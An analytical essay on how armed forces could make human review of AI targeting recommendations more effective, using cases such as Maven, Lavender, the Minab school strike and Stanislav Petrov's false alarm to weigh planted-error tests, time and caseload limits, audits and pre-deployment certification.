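Some causes of error are easy to teach. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition first learned from pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It proved unsuitable when Americans tried to use it to monitor refugees at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. An analyst who knew this would check the software's results more carefully whenever it was used in a new region.

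West Point cadets and advanced programmers did better, which gives some support to teaching reviewers the underlying job, but neither result comes from a test of training on known errors. Any benefit from training may also fade quickly, as the programmers' alertness seemed to after a visible failure.

Training takes analysts away from their work, and it must be repeated when the software changes. After dozens of changes to Maven, lessons based on the version used in February could be wrong by the autumn. A force that shows its analysts the same slides every year would have a record of training them but would teach them little about the current software.

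### Planting errors and counting how many people catch

A commander needs to know how good the review is before he can decide how far to rely on it. To find out, he could have a small team alter real files so that their target nominations were false, then slip them into the queue. The reviewer would later learn whether she had caught each error, and the commander would receive the catch rate for each type. A separate lock would have to keep planted targets from reaching a weapon, and the team would need to test it before doing anything else.

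A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. A unit that reviews 1,000 nominations a day could plant ten errors a day and have 100 results after ten days, for about 1 percent more work.

More planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people become reluctant to report things they rarely find. Airport security projects pictures of weapons onto scans of real bags partly for this reason. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominations are false. Planting another 100 false ones would raise their share to 10 percent. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to targeting, reviewers would miss 16 percent of errors instead of 30 percent, or one or two of the 10 real errors instead of three. For this modest gain, reviewers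 would have a tenth more files to check, and they would probably also reject more correct nominations.

Tests with planted errors don't measure how well reviewers normally catch mistakes if staff know when a test is coming or if every planted error is obvious, such as a target in the sea. A unit judged only on its catch rate could also score perfectly by rejecting every nomination, so the team has to count the correct ones that reviewers reject.

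### More time and fewer cases

ARI wants Congress to make human approval the default by requiring that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this rule if a mission made that necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian technical report on telling friend from foe in combat. A driver can see the traffic by looking up, but an officer can't tell from seven seconds at a screen whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

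The proposed five-second minimum would not have changed any of the four cases with a detailed public record. The officer who described approving Lavender's names took about 20 seconds over each, four times the minimum. Lavender and Maven propose targets to people, so a rule about autonomous engagement would not clearly apply to them. The Chinese ship case was an intelligence error. Patriot looks like the kind of defensive system that ARI would exempt. ARI says the Patriot crew had under ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute, which would easily have met the requirement.

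ARI presents the window as a precondition and acknowledges that operators also need training, better interfaces and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The window would mainly affect future weapons fast enough to leave a person no time to react.

For software that proposes targets, limiting the number of cases per reviewer would improve review more. At 20 minutes per target, a reviewer can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift. When the 25th arrives, the force would have to find another reviewer, postpone the target, or have the commander sign a statement that he is proceeding without review. Under pressure, commanders might sign these statements routinely, but investigators would at least know who had decided to skip the review.

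Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee better review. Shaw and Nave's time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, and the programmers who missed hidden mistakes had been free to take longer. A reviewer who has nothing further to check, or doesn't want to check, will just wait for the timer to run out.

### Answering for the work

Holding reviewers accountable for how they check a case is meant to give them a reason to use the time and evidence they have. The system would log which files a reviewer opened, which outside source she found, and whether she changed her judgment after seeing the AI's. A supervisor would pick a few cases at random and ask her to explain them. She would be judged on her checks rather than the result of the strike, because luck or deception can make the result a poor measure of how careful she was.

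In civilian experiments, people monitored automation more closely when they alone were responsible or expected feedback on their own performance. Payment with immediate feedback also led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong advice. In the film-trivia experiments, the penalty worked better when the researchers kept repeating it, so an analyst may respond more to a weekly audit than to the remote chance of a court martial.

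None of these people had to defend their procedure to a supervisor, and soldiers may respond differently. On a day with 1,000 cases, auditing one in 50 at 20 minutes each would take under seven hours. But supervisors might look only at the log, which a reviewer can fill by opening every file for three seconds.

Auditing only the reviewers would also be unfair if a commander had allowed them 20 seconds per name. Santoro argues in his article for the Modern War Institute that responsibility should extend to the people who design, buy, test and deploy a system. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. On that basis, an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear different responsibility from one who followed established protocols.

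*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, proposes that after grave civilian harm, the Pentagon itself should have to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so armed forces would resist such a pause.

An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation into the Minab school strike, but the report went to Centcom, which had carried out the strike, in April, according to an anonymous source in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The House's draft defence bill would give its Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times. That deadline would have little effect while officials maintain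 that the investigation is continuing.

### Judgment before deployment

Santoro thinks the most consequential human decisions come before anyone uses the system. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers must decide which white vans to treat as dangerous. Suppose 100 pass through a town and five carry explosives. A cautious setting flags two dangerous vans and one harmless one, while a broader setting flags four dangerous vans and eight harmless ones. Santoro wants leaders to choose in advance between missing more threats and endangering more civilians, and to apply that choice consistently, instead of leaving it to a tired soldier with seconds to decide.

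Leaders can make the choice well only if they know how the software performs where they will use it. ARI proposes that suppliers show this before they win a contract. Each system would have a standard document, called a model card, listing its tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. Trainers and the people who plant errors could also use the card. Certification would make new software arrive later but take no time during an operation. It would be of little use if a force bought a system tested in one region and used it in another, or kept the old certificate after changing the software.

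Under Santoro's scheme, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing. If the share of a program's nominations in residential areas suddenly rose from its usual tenth to a third, an operator could stop the program. Such monitoring would not have saved the school in Minab, because the known error there was one old record in a list of more than 1,000 targets.

Santoro gives no data to support his argument. The F/A-18's launch computer is an example in his favour, but its task is much simpler than targeting.

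#### The National Defense University's levels

Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, set out what people should contribute as software takes over more of the work.

| Level | What the software does | The person's role | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Interpret and validate the output |
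| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Decides, with some reliance on AI | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
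| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Has no oversight at the moment of action | Institutional control, testing before use and limits in doctrine |

To apply the levels, Annett and Giordano propose a command model called SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control). It would require human checkpoints when an operation crosses set escalation thresholds, produce outputs that people can inspect, and keep decision logs that auditors can read. Commanders could adjust the level of autonomy according to the risk.

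Most targeting software belongs at the model's first two levels. An important danger arises at level 2, where the software's ranking begins to shape an officer's view before any deliberation. This is a reason to record a human judgment before the officer sees the ranking. However, the requirement to question the model's logic does not specify how a commander would know that anybody had done so, and a tick box could satisfy it. The model also allows more autonomy when time is short, which is when people have the least chance to notice a mistake. Annett and Giordano report no trial of the model.

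### One report, from query to command

In an invented example, a staff officer asks an AI system what a warehouse in an enemy port contains. A database entry from eight years ago describes it as a naval store, and two later reports repeat that entry. A seafood company has since moved in. Its business listing is online, but the system ranks it too low to mention. The system answers, with 90 percent confidence, that the warehouse holds naval drones.

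| Step | What happens without the changes | What could stop the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The software relies on the old entry | A design rule against describing a site's current use from old evidence; a display that includes the business listing |
| Analyst's review | She finds three reports that agree and accepts the answer | A new photograph showing refrigerated lorries; training on stale records |
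| Written report | She puts the claim into the standard format | Marks showing that all three reports come from one entry |
| Legal and targeting review | Staff assess a strike on a naval store | The same marks, if a caseload limit leaves time to follow them |
| Command decision | The commander approves | A low catch rate for planted stale records, which leads him to ask for a photograph |

The new photograph is the most dependable of these because it shows what the building is now. The design rule would take effect earliest, but it would also delay correct claims about places that nobody has photographed recently. Provenance marks show that three apparent sources are really one, but they cannot prove the claim false, and a reader still has to decide that one source is too few.

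Asking the analyst to judge first could backfire here. If she has only the three old reports, she will write "naval store" herself and then take the machine's answer as confirmation. A five-second minimum would make no difference, and an audit would probably find the error after the strike. A re-review like Maven's might flag the listing, since its designers had this sort of inconsistency in mind.

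### How strong is the evidence?

This ranking puts changes with direct experimental support first, followed by those supported by individual cases, then those supported by argument. It is provisional because most of the experiments were designed to answer other questions, and research in medicine or aviation could change the position of several entries.

| Rank | Proposal | Results from military users | Results from other fields |
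|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answerability for process | No experiment | Feedback or sole responsibility made people monitor more; pay with feedback made them reject more wrong advice |
| 2 | Independent second source | No experiment; Minab shows the need | Pairs of searchers working blind found more targets |
| 3 | Planted errors | No published catch rates | People miss more when targets are rare, so planting should help |
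| 4 | Training on known errors | Cadets did better than civilians, without random assignment | Skilled programmers resolved more mistakes |
| 5 | Time and caseload limits | No separate test | Time limits reduced correct answers but barely changed reliance |
| 6 | Uncertainty and contrary evidence | Explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation | A short rationale did not stop people following wrong answers |
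| 7 | Judgment before advice | Aircraft studies did not compare the two orders | Blind inspectors searched longer; Merced volunteers still gave way |
| 8 | Provenance marks | Minab and the Chinese ship show the need | No experiment |
| 9 | Earlier judgment in design | Carrier launches, a much simpler task | Argument only |

The top two rankings are based on studies of civilians doing fairly simple tasks. The studies behind the fourth and sixth entries included military users but did not test whether the proposed change helped people catch more errors.

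Armed forces could use planted errors to test the other proposals as well as to measure reviewers. A force could randomly assign half of its review teams to a second-source rule, leave the rest as they were, and give both groups the same planted errors. If reviewers normally caught 50 percent and the rule raised that to 70 percent, a little over 90 planted errors in each group would give the force an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The force would need more planted errors if only a few analysts took part, because one careless person could account for many of the misses.

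## Should the last human decision be kept where review is weak?

Even with better forms of review, some reviewers will catch few errors because they have only seconds to decide or can check only the machine's own file. An armed force can keep requiring their approval, or it can drop the requirement and rely on decisions people made earlier. The choice depends on how many errors the approval stops and whether a human decision is worth having for other reasons.

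### Late overrides and the white van

Michael Santoro argues in a Modern War Institute article that armed forces should not rely on the last person in the chain to correct a system's mistakes. He accepts that human oversight can work in traffic management or routine policing, where people can see an error and revisit the decision. He thinks it works worst in combat, where there is little time and nobody can undo a strike.

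In Santoro's white van example, soldiers have little intelligence to go on, so they judge the van by how it moves, when it appears, how close it comes to known threats, and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Defenders of human control say that nobody can write this kind of judgment into software. Santoro replies that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. If they aren't, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

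Suppose, as before, that a broad setting flags four dangerous vans and eight harmless ones. If an exhausted operator cancels half the attacks at random, the rest hit two dangerous vans and four harmless ones, so two-thirds of the vans attacked are still harmless. The cautious setting also stops two dangerous vans, but it hits only one harmless van.

But an operator may also see something the software doesn't use. Her camera might show children climbing into a van, a clear cue that a program receiving only the van's colour and route would miss. Suppose such cues let her cancel five of the eight attacks on harmless vans and none of the others. Only three of the remaining seven vans would then be harmless. Santoro's argument allows for this, since the operators he considers unreliable are those who are under extreme time pressure and know no more than the system does.

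Critics also object that combat is too varied for any training data to cover. Santoro answers that a situation too new for the model will probably defeat a stressed operator as well. But the operator only has to notice that something is strange and hold fire, even if she can't identify the van correctly. Engineers can design software to hold fire in unfamiliar situations, but this works only if the software can detect them, and the overconfident Air Force targeting program suggests that it may not. People are unreliable here too, since participants in the film-trivia experiments rarely said "I don't know" once they had AI advice.

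Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, where they expect people to damage fast AI-enabled systems by trying to keep up with them. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women on an assembly line hide the chocolates they have no time to wrap. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster. Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A commander could then believe that people were still making decisions that the machine was in effect making.

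The argument is most convincing for a battle between large numbers of drones, where the enemy helps set the pace. Hill and Gerras also use Lavender as an example, citing an officer who said that the targets never ended and another 36,000 were waiting. Hill and Gerras think weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, but Lavender's targets were names on a list, and the army could have relieved the pressure by going through them more slowly.

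### Weapons that choose targets after launch

Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that people can keep meaningful human control over a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody watching. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The person deploying it therefore keeps it away from farms and building sites, or launches it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are not. She can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, require several sensors to agree, and load a list of markings it must not attack.

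Suppose a valley contains 20 tanks and five bulldozers by day, but 20 tanks and only one bulldozer at night. If a weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks and hits every vehicle in the valley, a fifth of the vehicles it hits by day will be civilian, compared with one in 21 at night. The user can therefore reduce the civilian share by attacking at night, even though the weapon is no better at telling the vehicles apart.

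Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Human Rights Watch, which he quotes, wants people to control individual attacks as well as overall operations. Wood replies that this standard would also rule out existing missile defences and vehicle protection systems, which often operate without a human in or on the loop. A state could exempt weapons that only intercept incoming missiles, but that exemption would not cover the anti-tank weapon, because destroying a tank can kill its crew.

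A harder problem is that the situation can change after launch. The bulldozers may come out at night to repair a road, and nobody can call the weapon back. The same is true of an artillery shell, but an autonomous weapon may search for much longer than a shell stays in the air. Wood accepts that a longer distance or delay calls for more precautions. He also assumes that users act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and says he is not necessarily arguing in favour of autonomous weapons.

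Someone can have control in Wood's sense and still make many mistakes. In his example, a thermostat makes his office too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. He controlled the thermostat but failed to think of his colleague. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends the anti-tank weapon to a busy building site controls it but uses it badly. The officer's control establishes who is responsible, but it does not make the builders safer.

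Wood also claims that decision-support software can weaken human control more than an autonomous weapon does, even when a person approves every strike. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the place, the likely bystanders and the necessary limits before launch. An analyst who receives a list of targets sees the machine's answer first and may adopt it, which Wood describes as the analyst offloading her will. He acknowledges that design and training can prevent this.

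The experimental evidence for this claim is mixed. Volunteers in the Merced drone simulation usually deferred to a robot, but the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of software than of human officers. An officer could also accept an autonomous weapon's default settings without reading them, in which case she would have given up the decision before the launch.

### Reasons other than accuracy

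Some people would want a human to decide even if a program identified targets as well as people do, or slightly better, partly because they think the law requires human judgment about civilian harm. Air Chief Marshal Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, wanted to keep not only the last person in the chain but also the commanders and analysts "who wrestle with ambiguity". On that view, a rushed approval at the end cannot replace judgment earlier in the chain.

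The argument from dignity is that someone who understands what death means should have to decide that this particular killing is justified. But meeting this demand may harm other people. If strikes with human approval killed ten people by mistake and strikes without it killed five, five more innocent people would die to respect the dignity of the people targeted. The argument is much easier to accept when requiring a human decision reduces accuracy only slightly.

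Weak review also does little for dignity. The officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a name on Lavender's list belonged to a man did not seriously consider that man's life. Software may make such consideration harder. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected the applicants. This effect may not extend to how officers see military targets, but if it does, it would undermine one of the main reasons for keeping officers in the loop.

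Restraint is hard to replace with rules, because leaders can build caution into a system only for situations they foresee. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using decision support, though they describe no test of this.

### What Stanislav Petrov's judgment can prove

The best-known example of human restraint is Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm during the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, checking satellite warnings of American missile launches. A siren sounded and the system reported one launch, followed by four more. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right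 only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. The satellite system had entered service only that year. He told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously clear, because it had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted it could do so in the circumstances. Radar operators also told him they had detected no missiles.

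The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because the radars would also have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. According to Forden and colleagues, radar could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning and satellites perhaps 30. Petrov later said the odds were "only 50/50" when he made his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). Forden and colleagues think the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an American missile base.

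A film about Petrov shows him refusing to be responsible for a nuclear war. Petrov said in an interview that he had no time to think about that and was trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He had minutes to do so, and could draw on radar reports and his knowledge of American strategy. His success therefore supports giving reviewers independent evidence more than it supports keeping a person who adds no accuracy.

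The Petrov case still gives some support to the argument from restraint. Under the protocol, Petrov was supposed to base his decision on the computer's readouts. Faced with even odds that the warning was real, he chose not to escalate. Someone who only followed the protocol would have passed the warning on.

Sources disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain in the political climate of 1983, but the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation. If Dvorkin was right, someone else would probably have caught the error.

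Petrov's success is also very weak evidence of how often people catch such errors. For one success in one attempt, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Even that interval assumes the case was chosen at random, but Petrov became famous because he was right. Earlier that month, human judgment had not stopped the Soviet Union from shooting down a Korean airliner that had drifted into its airspace, killing all 269 people aboard (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017).

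A meaningful success rate would also have to include real attacks, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night too. Petrov thought his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty. The following year, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, which would help any officer on duty.

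### The moral crumple zone

Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. He believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the satellite system was flawed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar pattern in accidents involving automated systems. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

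One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

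Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that focus on them and overlook the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored repeated trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her concept is a problem for anyone who wants a human to make the decision so that someone is accountable. If an officer has five seconds and a one-line summary, punishing that officer will not improve the summary or give the next officer more time. Likewise, blaming only the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado would not have loaded the missing identification codes.

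Before blaming an operator, investigators should ask what she could have seen and done in the time she had. A reviewer who had 20 minutes and never opened the photograph is far more to blame than one whose commander allowed her 20 seconds.

Removing the final approval could make it clearer that whoever deployed the system must answer for it, but that person can end up in a moral crumple zone too. Wood considers users in control of a weapon only if they understand it. If a supplier exaggerated how well the weapon recognises tanks, the officer who launched it might take the blame for the supplier's claim. Santoro's proposal to hold everyone in the chain responsible has the opposite weakness, because engineers, buyers and commanders could blame one another.

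### What the public wants

On 25 February 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, with a margin of error of two percentage points. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. While 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, 71 percent wanted the United States to research and develop them even if it chose not to deploy them.

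Such broad agreement gives a democratic government good reason to make a human final decision the default and to explain any exceptions publicly. It is also a reason to be honest about how much reviewers can do. Most respondents would probably not be satisfied with an officer who approves a target without reading the file, even though that approval would fit the wording of the survey question.

The 79 percent figure is not evidence that human approval prevents mistakes. The published question also leaves out drawbacks, such as a slower response to an incoming missile or more civilian deaths. Some people who answered "always" might make an exception for missile defence if asked about it.

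The same survey found that 75 percent thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, so at least 54 percent must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may want a human decision only until AI improves, while others may want one however accurate it becomes, and the survey results don't distinguish the two groups. Opinion may also have changed since the survey, which took place three days before the Minab school strike. At the time, more than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that prompted the survey.

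### Seconds, minutes and hours

Keeping the last human decision where review is weak is a much greater disadvantage in some situations than in others, depending mainly on how long the armed force can safely wait.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of waiting | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a rocket close to a base | Seconds | The rocket may hit the base | Very little |
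| Firing at a suspected missile heading for a Patriot battery | About a minute in the Tornado case | The crew may die | A quick check, if the equipment works |
| Reporting a satellite warning of nuclear attack | Minutes | Leaders lose some of their perhaps 30 minutes | Knowledge of strategy and a comparison with radar |
| Striking a building on a target list | Often hours or days | Usually small, unless the target can move | A new photograph or another source |

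Santoro's and Wood's arguments are most persuasive for missile defence. A delay may kill the people the system protects, and an operator who must approve every shot can add little. Commanders can make the important decisions earlier, by choosing when and where to allow automatic fire and by keeping friendly aircraft out of that area. Automatic fire is easier to justify during a heavy missile attack than it was in the 2003 Iraq war, when many friendly aircraft were flying and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

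For a building on a target list, waiting another hour may do very little harm, so the force can improve a weak review instead of abolishing it. Removing the human decision would give up a chance for legal judgment and restraint in return for speed that the force may not need. A mobile launcher that is about to fire is different, because people could die if the decision is delayed by a few minutes.

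Armed forces set many of their own targeting deadlines. The United States chose to strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war against Iran, and the school in Minab could not have moved or fired back. A commander who wants to skip human review for lack of time should first have to show that the enemy set the deadline.
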